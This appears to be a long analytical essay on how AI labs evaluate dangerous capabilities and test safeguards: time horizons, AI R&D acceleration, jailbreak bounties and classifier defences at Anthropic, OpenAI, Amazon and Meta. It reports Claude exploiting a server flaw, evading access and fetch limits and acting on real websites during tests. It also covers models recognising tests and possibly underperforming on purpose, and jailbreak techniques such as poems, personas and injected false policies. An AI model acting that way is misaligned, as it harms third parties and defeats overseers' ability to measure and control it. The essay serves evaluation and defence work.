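METR's tasks have clearer instructions than most jobs and are scored automatically, and the people whose times set the task lengths are new to the material. When Kwa and colleagues tested AI agents on a few real repairs to METR's own code, they found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of work by a new freelancer than by an experienced employee.

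Some developers now measure horizons on work inside their own companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal figures from OpenAI and from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon to argue that METR's results greatly overstate what models can do in real research. At 80% reliability, Naam's METR-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. But these estimates were converted from a general index of benchmark scores, not measured directly. If the internal figures reflect how long experienced staff take, the contractor effect could also explain much of the gap, though probably not all of it.

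AI research is particularly important because a model that is good at it could speed up the development of its successors. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for this speed-up. As *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises it, the threshold is met when AI capabilities progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

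METR investigated the same question with unusual access to the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

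Cotra, who didn't work on the assessment, concludes that Anthropic seems to have crossed the threshold already. The central estimate supports her, but the lower end of the interval is well short of a doubling. If AI caused only 60% of the extra speed, AI alone would have made progress 1.6 times as fast, so whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold also depends on how strictly it interprets the requirement about causes.

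Outsiders can't settle this themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. Even so, this kind of assessment avoids a weakness of the time horizon, because it looks for the outcome that the threshold describes instead of inferring it from practice tasks.

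### What product testers would have to learn, and what they know already

Product red-teaming includes little work of this kind. METR's evaluators write tasks, hire people to attempt them, time those people and check the scoring, which is closer to setting an exam. They don't attack the model, and many of the tasks involve no attack at all. When a model fixes a bug in a molecular simulation, there is no victim and no weakness for Microsoft's testers to record. A product red team would have to learn most of this work from scratch, and METR's results suggest that AI models can't yet design the evaluations for them.

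Experience testing agents does carry over. Someone has to connect the model to its tools, find out why a run stopped, and decide whether the tool or the model was at fault. Microsoft's testers did similar work when they connected a language model to speech software for the phone scam.

Security testers' suspicion of other people's software would help too. METR uses keyword searches and language models to flag runs that may involve cheating, then has several people review them. Before any model attempts a task, a security tester could try to get full marks on it without doing the work. Closing the loopholes they found would leave METR with fewer runs to argue about.

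The most valuable contribution is probably secure isolation of the test environment. An agent may act for hours in each run, and there are many runs. If one run in 500 went beyond its limits, the chance of at least one such run in 1,000 would be:

1 − (1 − 0.002)^1000 ≈ 0.86

### Real websites in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) shows why that matters. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It got around restrictions on data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House. The company judged the real-world impact minimal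 and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins during its cyber evaluations.

The Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR notes in *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026) that the cases Anthropic described in detail arose during ordinary work such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms. A company that isolated only its cyber tests would have missed them. Most of the cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, in which a model that can't finish a task as instructed works around the obstacle instead of stopping. This complicates autonomy evaluation, because a model also needs persistence to finish an eight-hour task. Training that stops a model from giving up too early, as o1 often did, might also make it less willing to stop at a boundary.

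Anthropic thinks some of these failures might not have happened if the tasks had clearly stated the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Security testers normally agree on such a scope with a client before testing its systems, so a product security team could write these instructions with little training. Clear instructions aren't sufficient protection, however, because real users give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

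Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. It had already been strengthening its controls. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also searched recent transcripts and found configuration mistakes that models had used, though none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

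The UK AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its own incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the Institute reassessed how it designs the tests and resumed most evaluation work around the start of October, with tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring. These controls can affect the measurements. If a monitor ends a run early, the evaluators have to decide whether to count it as a failure or leave it out, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results show how much that decision can matter.

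### Models that recognise a test

Isolation can also make a test easier to recognise. For example, a practice website may have only a few pages, or a search tool may never return anything recent. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often recognise tests and may then give the answers evaluators expect. It advises developers to make tool responses and data realistic, because inconsistencies can reveal the test.

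Product testers seldom had to consider this. The outdated FFmpeg component that Microsoft's team found had the same flaw whether or not anyone was testing it.

If a model used its suspicion to underperform, its measured time horizon could be much too low. For example, a model with a true horizon of 16 hours and a β of 0.7 would complete 80% of four-hour tasks. If it deliberately failed half of the runs it could have completed on tasks of four hours or more, evaluators would see a 40% success rate at four hours and might put its horizon near four hours, a quarter of the true figure. This example is hypothetical, but OpenAI's tests of Astra showed that a model can hide deliberate mistakes when told to.

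Tests of whether a model stays within its limits are even more vulnerable, since a model that recognises the test can behave well until it is over. It is also dangerous for an agent to mistake real systems for a simulation, because it may then do things to them that it would otherwise avoid. Anthropic's evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation before the four break-ins.

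Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but such signs may not always appear. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Evaluators can also partly check for suspicion by running the same tasks in a more realistic setting. If the results change, the model may be reacting to the test, but if they don't, it may have recognised both versions as tests.

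Observing models in ordinary work avoids some of this difficulty. AIAIAI.FYI reports that OpenAI runs fixed tests, monitors its models during training and internal use, and uses AI agents to look for misbehaviour. A large product company has plenty of such work to observe. It could compare the length of tasks that its own staff successfully hand to a model with the horizon measured in the laboratory, if someone records how long those tasks would have taken a person.

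## Safeguard tests: where product red-teaming skills are used again

Once evaluators find that a model could seriously help someone make a weapon, or can't rule it out, the case for release depends on safeguards, and testers have to try to break them. Jailbreaking skills, which were of little use in a biology trial, are useful again here. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a detailed account of such testing for models whose dangerous abilities they suspected but had not established.

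### Claude Opus 4 and the 50-hour jailbreak

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter rules for deploying a model and protecting it from theft. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided after Claude Sonnet 3.7 to apply ASL-3 to its next frontier model, whether or not the model turned out to need it. Anthropic wanted to be ready and to start finding faults in the protections early.

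Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a threat model in which an attacker with basic technical training would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months, so one leaked fact would matter little. Anthropic most wanted to prevent a universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on most questions in a field without making the answers much worse.

The main defence was a set of classifiers, separate language models that monitor the conversation as it happens and block dangerous exchanges. Anthropic also ran slower checks afterwards, hired firms to watch forums and black markets, and offered outsiders a bug bounty of up to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak.

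The largest published test was a public challenge against earlier classifiers. Participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and a grader scored each answer against a rubric. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four managed all eight. Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours and that the average was 50. After getting seven answers, each of them needed at least three more hours to get the eighth.

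Fifty hours is little more than a working week, so someone planning a months-long project could spare the time. It is more reassuring that only about 1% of these participants succeeded, even with feedback from the grader that a real attacker would lack. But if one person succeeds and posts the method online, others can use it.

Anthropic also found that the jailbroken answers were less detailed. The jailbreaks' average scores on the eight questions add up to 38.7 points, which is 69% of the helpful-only model's total of about 56. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants moved on as soon as they passed a question. The pass marks add up to 35, so someone who stopped exactly at each one would have scored 63% of the helpful-only total even with a method that could extract everything.

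Anthropic got better evidence from a small trial. It asked 24 people with technical backgrounds but no biology experience to spend up to 16 hours each planning how to acquire a virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a helpful-only model, and eight had a model with safeguards, plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, while the helpful-only group did significantly better than both. This design combines red-teaming with an uplift trial to measure how much help a model still gives after someone has beaten its safeguards.

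With eight people in each group, though, the trial could reliably detect only a very large difference. For an 80% chance of detection, the gap would have to be about:

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/8) = 1.4 standard deviations

So the trial could have missed useful help from the jailbreak. The result also covers only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks degrade answers as much.

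Anthropic deployed different classifiers from the ones people attacked in the challenge. The deployed classifiers were smaller and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, and at first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic tested them by replaying successful attacks from earlier testing. They blocked 98.3% of these attacks, compared with 93.1% for an older version in which nobody had found a universal jailbreak after more than 3,000 hours of attacks. That is a good sign, but people who attack a new system will also try new methods.

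Before launching Opus 4, Anthropic ran a bug bounty with the security company HackerOne, using the new classifiers to guard Sonnet 3.7. This and other testing found several jailbreaks that could extract relevant information, usually of much lower quality. Anthropic identified fixes, released Opus 4 and continued the bounty on the live system. It can retrain a classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and check it in another hour or two, though deployment may take days. In one experiment, retraining on earlier attacks cut the success rate of later ones from 11% to 0.53%. It also raised the false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%, so patches can block more legitimate questions.

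Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Over a 60-day project, that could mean six to twelve days when an attacker could use one. The interruptions are a serious obstacle if the attacker needs advice each time an experiment goes wrong, but they matter much less if the attacker can save up questions and ask them all on one of those days. Anthropic thinks sustained help is far more useful than intermittent help but admits it can't be confident. Jailbreakers can't settle this question, because it depends on how people use a model's help in a laboratory.

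### ChatGPT agent and the seven universal attacks

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. Earlier models had come close to the High threshold, and OpenAI thought a series of small improvements could take a model past it even if no single improvement looked alarming.

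OpenAI and outside biosecurity experts mapped how someone might acquire or modify a known virus, and recorded dozens of tactics and techniques for each phase. The format would be familiar to a Microsoft tester, but the content came from specialists. They identified as critical the steps that an attacker can't skip, that several kinds of attacker share, and in which AI plays a central part.

OpenAI used several layers of safeguards. It trained the model to refuse help with weapons and to give only general answers on risky biology. A fast classifier picked out biology conversations, and a slower reasoning model checked whether each reply was safe to show. Staff could ban users and, in extreme cases, notify the police.

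OpenAI published results for each layer. Training alone produced a safe reply to 88% of difficult prompts from red-teamers with relevant doctorates. The fast classifier caught 96% of biology content, and the reasoning monitor caught 84% of the dangerous material in a set chosen to be hard. If the layers failed independently, the share of dangerous requests that got through would be:

0.121 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 0.024

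That is about 2.4%. The figure could be much lower for ordinary requests, because OpenAI chose hard ones, and much higher against someone who had found a weakness common to all the layers, as most of the human testers were trying to do.

| Testers | Effort | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| 16 red-teamers with biosafety-relevant doctorates | 179 submissions | 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds |
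| FAR.AI, a safety research organisation | 40 hours over two weeks | Three partial vulnerabilities, none of which beat every layer |
| UK AI Security Institute | Four rounds of attacks and fixes | Seven universal attacks |

The first group's results show why grading needs care. The red-teamers considered 110 of their submissions unsafe and flagged the other 69 for review, including 25 in which the model had been too cautious. Only 16 of the 179 had rubrics that exceeded the thresholds. A product team that logged every alarming reply as a failure would have had a much longer list of failures and little idea which ones mattered.

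OpenAI fixed the problems behind the 16 submissions or, after review, decided that the content was allowed. It also patched all seven universal attacks before release. The UK AI Security Institute had seen the monitor's reasoning and the text of OpenAI's policies, so the same attacks would have been harder for an ordinary attacker to find. The institute started testing on an older model and an earlier version of the safeguards, and its attacks later worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent.

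AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* makes the fair criticism that, even after the fixes, nobody knows how hard the next vulnerability is to find. The seven patched attacks may have been the system's only serious weaknesses, or just as many as the testers had time to find. OpenAI planned to give the Institute the updated system for further testing, and later described the work as a continuing collaboration that also covered GPT-5. A useful retest would measure how long the same testers took to find an eighth attack.

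OpenAI also tested whether novices could get help from ChatGPT agent with its safeguards in place. Participants could use only ordinary internet resources for one quiz about creating a dangerous biological agent, and could also use ChatGPT agent for another. For a toxin, the average score was 45% without ChatGPT agent and 51% with it. For anthrax, the averages were 38% and 37%. OpenAI tested whether the effect was larger than 0.6 standard deviations and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. Testing instead for an effect smaller than 0.6 gives p-values of roughly 0.05 and 0.01, which is reasonable evidence that the effect was below that size, though a modest benefit remains possible.

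In a separate exercise, OpenAI sent two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process, and staff reviewed and banned the testers' accounts. An attacker who can keep trying indefinitely has a much better chance of succeeding than one who loses access after a few suspicious requests.

### The cost of getting many answers

The value of a universal jailbreak is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose an attacker needs 30 answers and each attempt has an independent 2.4% chance of getting past the safeguards. The attacker will need about 1,250 attempts, of which roughly 1,220 will fail. If each failure carries a 1% risk of a ban (an invented figure), the chance of keeping the same account to the end is:

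0.99^1220 ≈ 0.000005

That is about five in a million. The attacker could open new accounts, but each one would take time and add to the risk of attracting attention. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker needs only 30 attempts and might never trigger a block.

An attack success rate doesn't distinguish between these situations. If one of 42 strategies worked every time and the others always failed, the average would also be 2.4%. A product team might be pleased with that figure, but a laboratory protecting a dangerous model would have to delay the release or block the strategy that worked.

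This way of reading results should suit Microsoft's testers, who already think about an attacker's costs. Anthropic's top bounty works out at $520 an hour for a jailbreak that takes 50 hours. That may be enough to persuade a skilled hobbyist to report the jailbreak, but a terrorist group might be willing to pay more for it.

Specialists don't have to do all the attacking. In Anthropic's challenge, people could attack the classifiers without knowing any chemistry because they could use the rubric to judge whether an answer was good enough. Experts had to decide what a dangerous answer contained, but a good product red-teamer could then do much of the attacking.

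### Claude Fable 5 in 2026

By 2026, Anthropic could offer its strongest models to everyone only if the safeguards worked. In June, it launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5.

SC Media summarises the tests in the system card. A public bug bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, and only two jailbreaks worked on particular tasks, which Anthropic described as simpler and more dual-use. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions produced none. The security firm 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying to create ransomware with an older model behind Fable's safeguards and failed. Another partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on the launch version, and the model complied with none of its single-message requests for help with cyberattacks. Other outside testers found a handful of jailbreaks.

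The public bounty's 1,000 hours were spread over 100,000 attempts, an average of 36 seconds each, so much of the effort must have been automated or hasty. Successful participants in the 2025 challenge needed 50 hours each on average. At most 20 people could have spent that long on Fable 5 within the 1,000 hours, and probably far fewer did. Laboratories would make such results more informative by reporting how many testers worked for 10, 50 or 100 hours.

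About three weeks after the launch, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a jailbreak technique had prompted US export controls. The models returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. So testing changed the product both before and after release, and the later change was much more disruptive.

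The episode is also a reason to be careful about applying the biology threat model to cybersecurity. A novice trying to make a virus may need dozens of good answers, but one working exploit can be enough to break into a computer. A jailbreak that works on only one task is therefore a more serious failure in cybersecurity, and testers who search only for universal jailbreaks could miss it.

The next version, Claude Fable 5.1, came out in September. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic kept the biology safeguards from Fable 5. It chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the new model had stronger cyber skills, accepting that the classifiers would block some harmless work. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

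OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra look even more like ordinary software testing. OpenAI reran jailbreaks found in earlier rounds to check that they no longer worked, then launched new automated attacks. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers around the model add protection, and OpenAI makes the model more cautious with accounts it considers risky.

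### Assuming the capability instead of measuring it

A company with a strong product red team might conclude that it doesn't need months of capability evaluation, reasoning that a model's safety for release depends on its safeguards and that its testers are good at breaking safeguards.

Somebody has to decide what the safeguards should stop. OpenAI's definition of a critical step includes a judgement that AI would play a central part in it, and making that judgement requires knowing what AI can do. Anthropic's automated tests counted an attack as successful only if the reply contained at least half as much detail as a helpful-only model would give. Without a helpful-only model, or some other measure of a useful answer, the testers could count rule violations but couldn't tell which were dangerous. They could spend weeks defending a model that has no dangerous capabilities, or approve weak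 filters on one that has many.

A company could reasonably assume that its model is dangerous and add safeguards without waiting for proof. Anthropic and OpenAI both did something like this in 2025, and OpenAI did it again with the reasoning model in GPT-5. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. This caution spares a company from waiting for slow and ambiguous trials, and it protects the public if poor elicitation has made the model look weaker than it is.

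But both companies tested their models first, and assumed the capability where the results were close and did not settle the question. OpenAI ran a long series of biology tests, some with SecureBio, before deciding that ChatGPT agent was close enough to the threshold to treat as High. It also tested the agent's cyber skills and found them below High. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4 and found that it did not approach the ASL-3 threshold, so it kept that model under the ordinary rules. For Opus 4, it still had to establish that the model did not need ASL-4, the next level of protection.

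A company that skipped dangerous-capability tests would have to guess how dangerous its model is. If it guessed too low, it might choose safeguards designed to stop novices for a model that could help experts make new weapons. Safeguards that take fifty hours to jailbreak may deter a novice, but a well-funded group could pay several people to do the work.

Assuming too much mostly hurts legitimate users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the company tuned the safeguards to be conservative, and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Biologists evidently accounted for a large share of these triggers, since *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

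False alarms are hard to avoid when real attackers are rare. Suppose one biology conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 84% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag about 120 harmless conversations for every dangerous one it catches. That many false alarms may be acceptable for a model that could help kill thousands of people, but they are hard to justify for one that couldn't. The company can't tell which kind of model it has without the evaluation it skipped. Anthropic left open the possibility of returning Opus 4 to its ordinary protections if further tests showed that it didn't need ASL-3. A company that isn't running such tests will never have a good reason to relax its assumption.

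Safeguards of this kind don't help with some threats and releases. A filter that blocks a user's dangerous request does little about a model that sabotages its developer's work without being asked. And if a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download them and run the model without the filters.

Assuming that a model has the dangerous capability makes most sense as a temporary measure for a model that people can use only through the company's own service. Microsoft could have done this with MAI-Thinking-1, using public results from stronger models to choose a cautious level. Its red team already had the skills to attack the resulting filters, but Microsoft would still have needed biologists to decide what the filters should block and to judge whatever got through.

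## Amazon and Meta: how two other large companies built capability evaluation

Microsoft's red team does much of its own cyber testing but relies on outside partners for knowledge of weapons. Amazon and Meta have published details of their own evaluations, which show that Amazon largely works the same way. Meta also gets knowledge of weapons from outside, but its evaluations come from a new group whose leaders had already helped design tests of dangerous capabilities.

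### Amazon's tests of Nova Premier

Amazon's red-teaming covers safety, security, privacy, fairness and veracity, according to the company's entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. It uses people, automated tools and outside firms for this work, and brings in specialised firms and academics for testing related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

In February 2025 Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework, which sets one critical threshold each for weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. A model crosses the weapons threshold if its expert-level instruction would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon, and this help goes materially beyond what public tools offer.

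*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) applied the framework to what was then Amazon's most capable model. The evaluation started with public question sets, on which Nova Premier scored 84% for hazardous biology and 66% for hazardous chemistry, two or three points above its predecessor, Nova Pro. The gain was larger for finding errors in laboratory procedures, where Nova Pro scored 34% and Nova Premier scored 48%.

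An outside firm, Nemesys Insights, then selected 120 prompts about synthetic biology, microbiology and delivery systems. Three subject-matter experts graded each answer without seeing one another's scores or, presumably, knowing which model had written it. Nova Premier refused 17% of the prompts, partly deflected another 18% and answered the remaining 78 prompts directly. The experts had marked 44 of those 78 as ones the model should definitely not answer. Amazon reports this as a failure rate of 61%, which implies that the experts had marked about 72 of the 120 prompts this way.

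A product red team would report a serious safeguard failure here. For a capability evaluation, the quality of the answers matters more. The experts rated the direct answers 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy but only 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological threats. Amazon says its method includes uplift studies, but this exercise had no comparison group working without the model. The prompts also didn't cover chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

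Amazon's cybersecurity teams did the hands-on cyber tests. They tried to get Nova Premier to develop malware that security software wouldn't detect, choosing tactics from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. They also gave it old versions of open-source programs, with known flaws that the developers later fixed, to see whether it would find the flaws by itself. Product security teams know this kind of work well, and the main finding was also about the product. The teams reported that the model had "capable guardrails", because it deflected the requests or set off content filters when the requests became more advanced.

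That finding doesn't show how much the model could do without the guardrails. The same problem affected Amazon's 40 capture-the-flag challenges, on which Nova Premier did no better than Nova Pro. In one challenge, the model planned an attack correctly, but a content filter stopped it before it could write the final exploit. Krishna and colleagues suggest that safety training also limited its performance in others, in which case the lack of improvement over Nova Pro is partly a result of Amazon's safeguards.

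To test for automated AI research capability, Amazon used RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks. It also ran 100 simulations in which one AI agent invented a scenario, several copies of the target model worked or competed in it, and other models judged their behaviour. These simulations are close to automated product red-teaming. The judges flagged behaviour in 56% of the scenarios with Nova Premier and 33% of those with Nova Pro. Amazon reviewed the flagged behaviour and decided that none of it crossed a threshold, but it had not specified what number or kind of flags would.

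METR reviewed transcripts from six of the RE-Bench tasks and rescored the model's work by hand. Every solution either didn't work or was much worse than the reference solution, and METR judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. It also noticed that Amazon had left its policy filters on during the simulations, and recommended repeating some simulations with the safeguards disabled.

Amazon concluded that Nova Premier was safe to release and wrote that external reviewers agreed. METR's published judgement covers only the threshold for AI research.

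### An uplift study with nearly 800 people

Amazon's next report, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, January 2026), covers a reasoning model and describes much more ambitious weapons-related testing. Nemesys ran an uplift study with nearly 800 participants, about five times as many as in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

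Amazon needed such a study because it could no longer use the question sets to rule out the danger. Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29% on the Virology Capabilities Test, above the experts' average of 22.1%.

Nemesys found that the model was below the weapons threshold overall, but that it meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded to this finding by extending its filters and monitoring more conversations on the subject. Testing only whether the model refused requests would probably have missed the problem.

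Amazon doesn't publish the size of the improvement, the participants' backgrounds, the tasks, or how Nemesys divided people into groups. Suppose it split 800 people evenly among the four kinds of weapon and gave the model to half of each group. With 100 people on each side of a comparison, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of:

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/100) ≈ 0.4 standard deviations

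Anthropic's trial with eight people per group could reliably detect only a difference of 1.4 or more. So the Nemesys study may be among the most informative that any developer has paid for, but readers can't check whether it is.

It's also unclear whether the participants used a version with safeguards. Amazon takes the results for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as confirmation that its safety systems work, which suggests that the safeguards were on. If so, the study doesn't show what the model could do for someone who got past them. The radiological finding would also be more worrying, because participants got help despite the safeguards.

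The cyber tests improved too. Testers connected Nova 2.0 Lite to Hack The Box, a platform of practice networks. They first let the model work alone, then gave it extra context where it had failed, and finally had people work with it. Amazon compared the results with a human baseline, which it had not reported for Nova Premier. It found only a marginal gain, in cloud security. The model improved by 7.5% on the capture-the-flag challenges, presumably by solving three more out of 40, which could be chance. Amazon doesn't name an outside firm for any of this work.

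METR again reviewed the AI research results and found the model below the threshold. This time Amazon also gave METR information to help it rule out severe under-elicitation.

Amazon promised to publish reports on the other Nova 2 models as they became generally available. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Nova (Amazon)*, Nova 2 Pro and Nova 2 Omni were still in preview in mid-2026, though some customers had early access. Under Amazon's promise, those customers could use the models before the company had to publish an evaluation.

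### Muse Spark Contemplating

Meta created a unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 after spending nine months rebuilding its AI technology from the ground up. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced a stricter safety framework to replace the company's previous one.

Under the new framework, a model is high risk if it could substantially contribute to one of several threat scenarios, such as a small, unskilled group learning to carry out complex biological work. Meta can release a high-risk model only if safeguards reduce the remaining risk to "moderate or lower".

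Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a version of Muse Spark in which several AI agents work on a problem together before it answers. The AI Security Team signed the report in June, along with a team that combines preparedness (Meta's term for work on catastrophic risks), red-teaming and alignment. This second team is therefore responsible for both what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold.

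| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark Contemplating |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 49.7% | 51.9% |
| Questions on high-priority human pathogens | 55.7% | 60.9% |
| Molecular biology troubleshooting | 54.4% | 52.0% |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | 87.3% | 93.7% |
| Harmful biology prompts refused | 98.0% | 95.4% |
| Chemical weapons prompts refused | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Cyber misuse prompts that at least one jailbreak defeated | 9.0% | 7.2% |

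Meta removed refusals before it calculated the capability scores, so that a cautious model wouldn't score as if it lacked knowledge. The new version did somewhat better in biology overall. Meta could not rule out high risk in chemistry and biology if the model had no safeguards. It had reached the same conclusion for Muse Spark.

The most direct evidence for that conclusion came from the earlier model. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, describes 44 tasks that Meta built with the contractor Faculty and other specialists. Each task represents a step where a real attacker would probably get stuck without help. Meta counted the model's help as at least possibly enabling if its answers earned half the available points on average. Muse Spark reached that level on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 tasks on planning and carrying out an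 attack.

An unnamed model that anyone can download reached it on 8, 9 and 12. In total, Muse Spark passed 30 tasks and the downloadable model passed 29, so Muse Spark may have added little to what attackers already had. Meta still made the cautious choice to treat Muse Spark as high risk, which made sense especially because the models had no tools and would probably have done better with them. The grading is questionable, though. Meta used the downloadable model to grade the answers, including its own, and the experts disagreed so much about what counted as a critical failure that Meta left such failures out of the results.

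Jailbreaking, a skill product red-teamers already have, was also useful for measuring capability. Even Muse Spark's helpful-only version refused many of the bottleneck tasks, because Meta couldn't remove all the safety training. The testers got past these refusals by rewriting the model's instructions to include a false safety policy that allowed the subject.

### A cyber rating that depended on the product

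For cybersecurity, the June evaluation relied heavily on Muse Spark's results. That model had solved 65% of the challenges in Cybench, a capture-the-flag benchmark, compared with 93% for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta assumed that Contemplating would be about as capable as Muse Spark, because users could reach it only through a chat window without the tools needed for an attack.

Meta did check one way that assumption could fail, which is that several agents working together might solve problems a single agent couldn't. Testers tried both approaches on some of the hardest challenges, with the same budget for each, from $10 to $500 per challenge. At every budget, repeated independent runs of Muse Spark solved more challenges than a system that imitated Contemplating. Comparing them at equal budgets is sound because an attacker with $500 can choose either approach.

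In another test, the model had to manipulate a victim over several messages. Contemplating refused every prompt, so Meta published no capability score. Amazon's testers could also have withheld a score when filters interrupted Nova Premier.

Meta rated Contemplating's cyber risk as moderate or lower. Five weeks later it released Muse Spark 1.1 to outside developers, who could connect it to their own tools. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives a Cybench score of 93% for a helpful-only version, and Meta could no longer rule out that the model would be high risk without safeguards. But the model solved only 5 of ExploitGym's 869 challenges within two hours. Microsoft reported a score of zero on ExploitGym for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash but didn't publish a risk level. Meta's reports are more useful here because readers can see what the company concluded from a weak score.

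The change from June to July shows a risk in rating a model only for the product it is about to go into. The June rating was reasonable for a chat window but would have been a poor guide to what someone could do with stolen weights.

### Safeguards and product tests at Meta

Meta released Contemplating after deciding that the safeguards it had built for Muse Spark were still adequate. To test them, it sent 501 prompts on dangerous biology and an internal set on chemical weapons, in English and other common languages. It also rewrote the prompts with five standard jailbreaks, including a fictional persona, poems, and two kinds of odd-looking text generated by computation. Siva Kumar's team at Microsoft had looked for such text on jailbreak forums and found none.

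Contemplating refused more than 90% of the biology prompts under every attack. The most effective attack used poems, and Contemplating still refused 91.8% of the prompts. But without any attack, it failed to refuse about 23 of the 501 prompts, compared with about 10 for Muse Spark. Meta doesn't say how useful those answers were, so the increase could be trivial or serious.

The larger weakness is that all five attacks were fixed templates. Meta lists attacks that adapt to the model's replies as a possible future addition to these tests. In Meta's own product testing in April, an AI attacker that adapted over several messages had already got Muse Spark to break Meta's content rules in 45% of cases, compared with 38% for GPT-5.4 and 32% for Claude Opus 4.6. That test used the model without the filters in the finished product and wasn't specifically about weapons. Still, anyone who wanted help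 with a weapon could adapt their attacks too, as the successful participants in Anthropic's challenge did for 50 hours on average.

Meta's product testing in April covered jailbreaks, harmful instructions planted in material that an agent reads, and content policy violations in many languages and several media. An outside human red team found a handful of working jailbreaks, most of which Meta fixed before launch. Meta publishes no scores for content safety, but says it set its standards partly by looking at competing systems. That may be reasonable for offensive content, where users can compare products, but it would be a poor way to decide how much help with a weapon is acceptable, since every company's standards could weaken at the same time.

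For cyber misuse, Meta tried 22 jailbreak templates on each of 600 prompts. At least one template worked on 7.2% of the prompts, compared with 32% to 59% for rival models. Meta acknowledges that the comparison favors its own system, because it tested a finished consumer product against rivals' services for developers, which may have looser filters.

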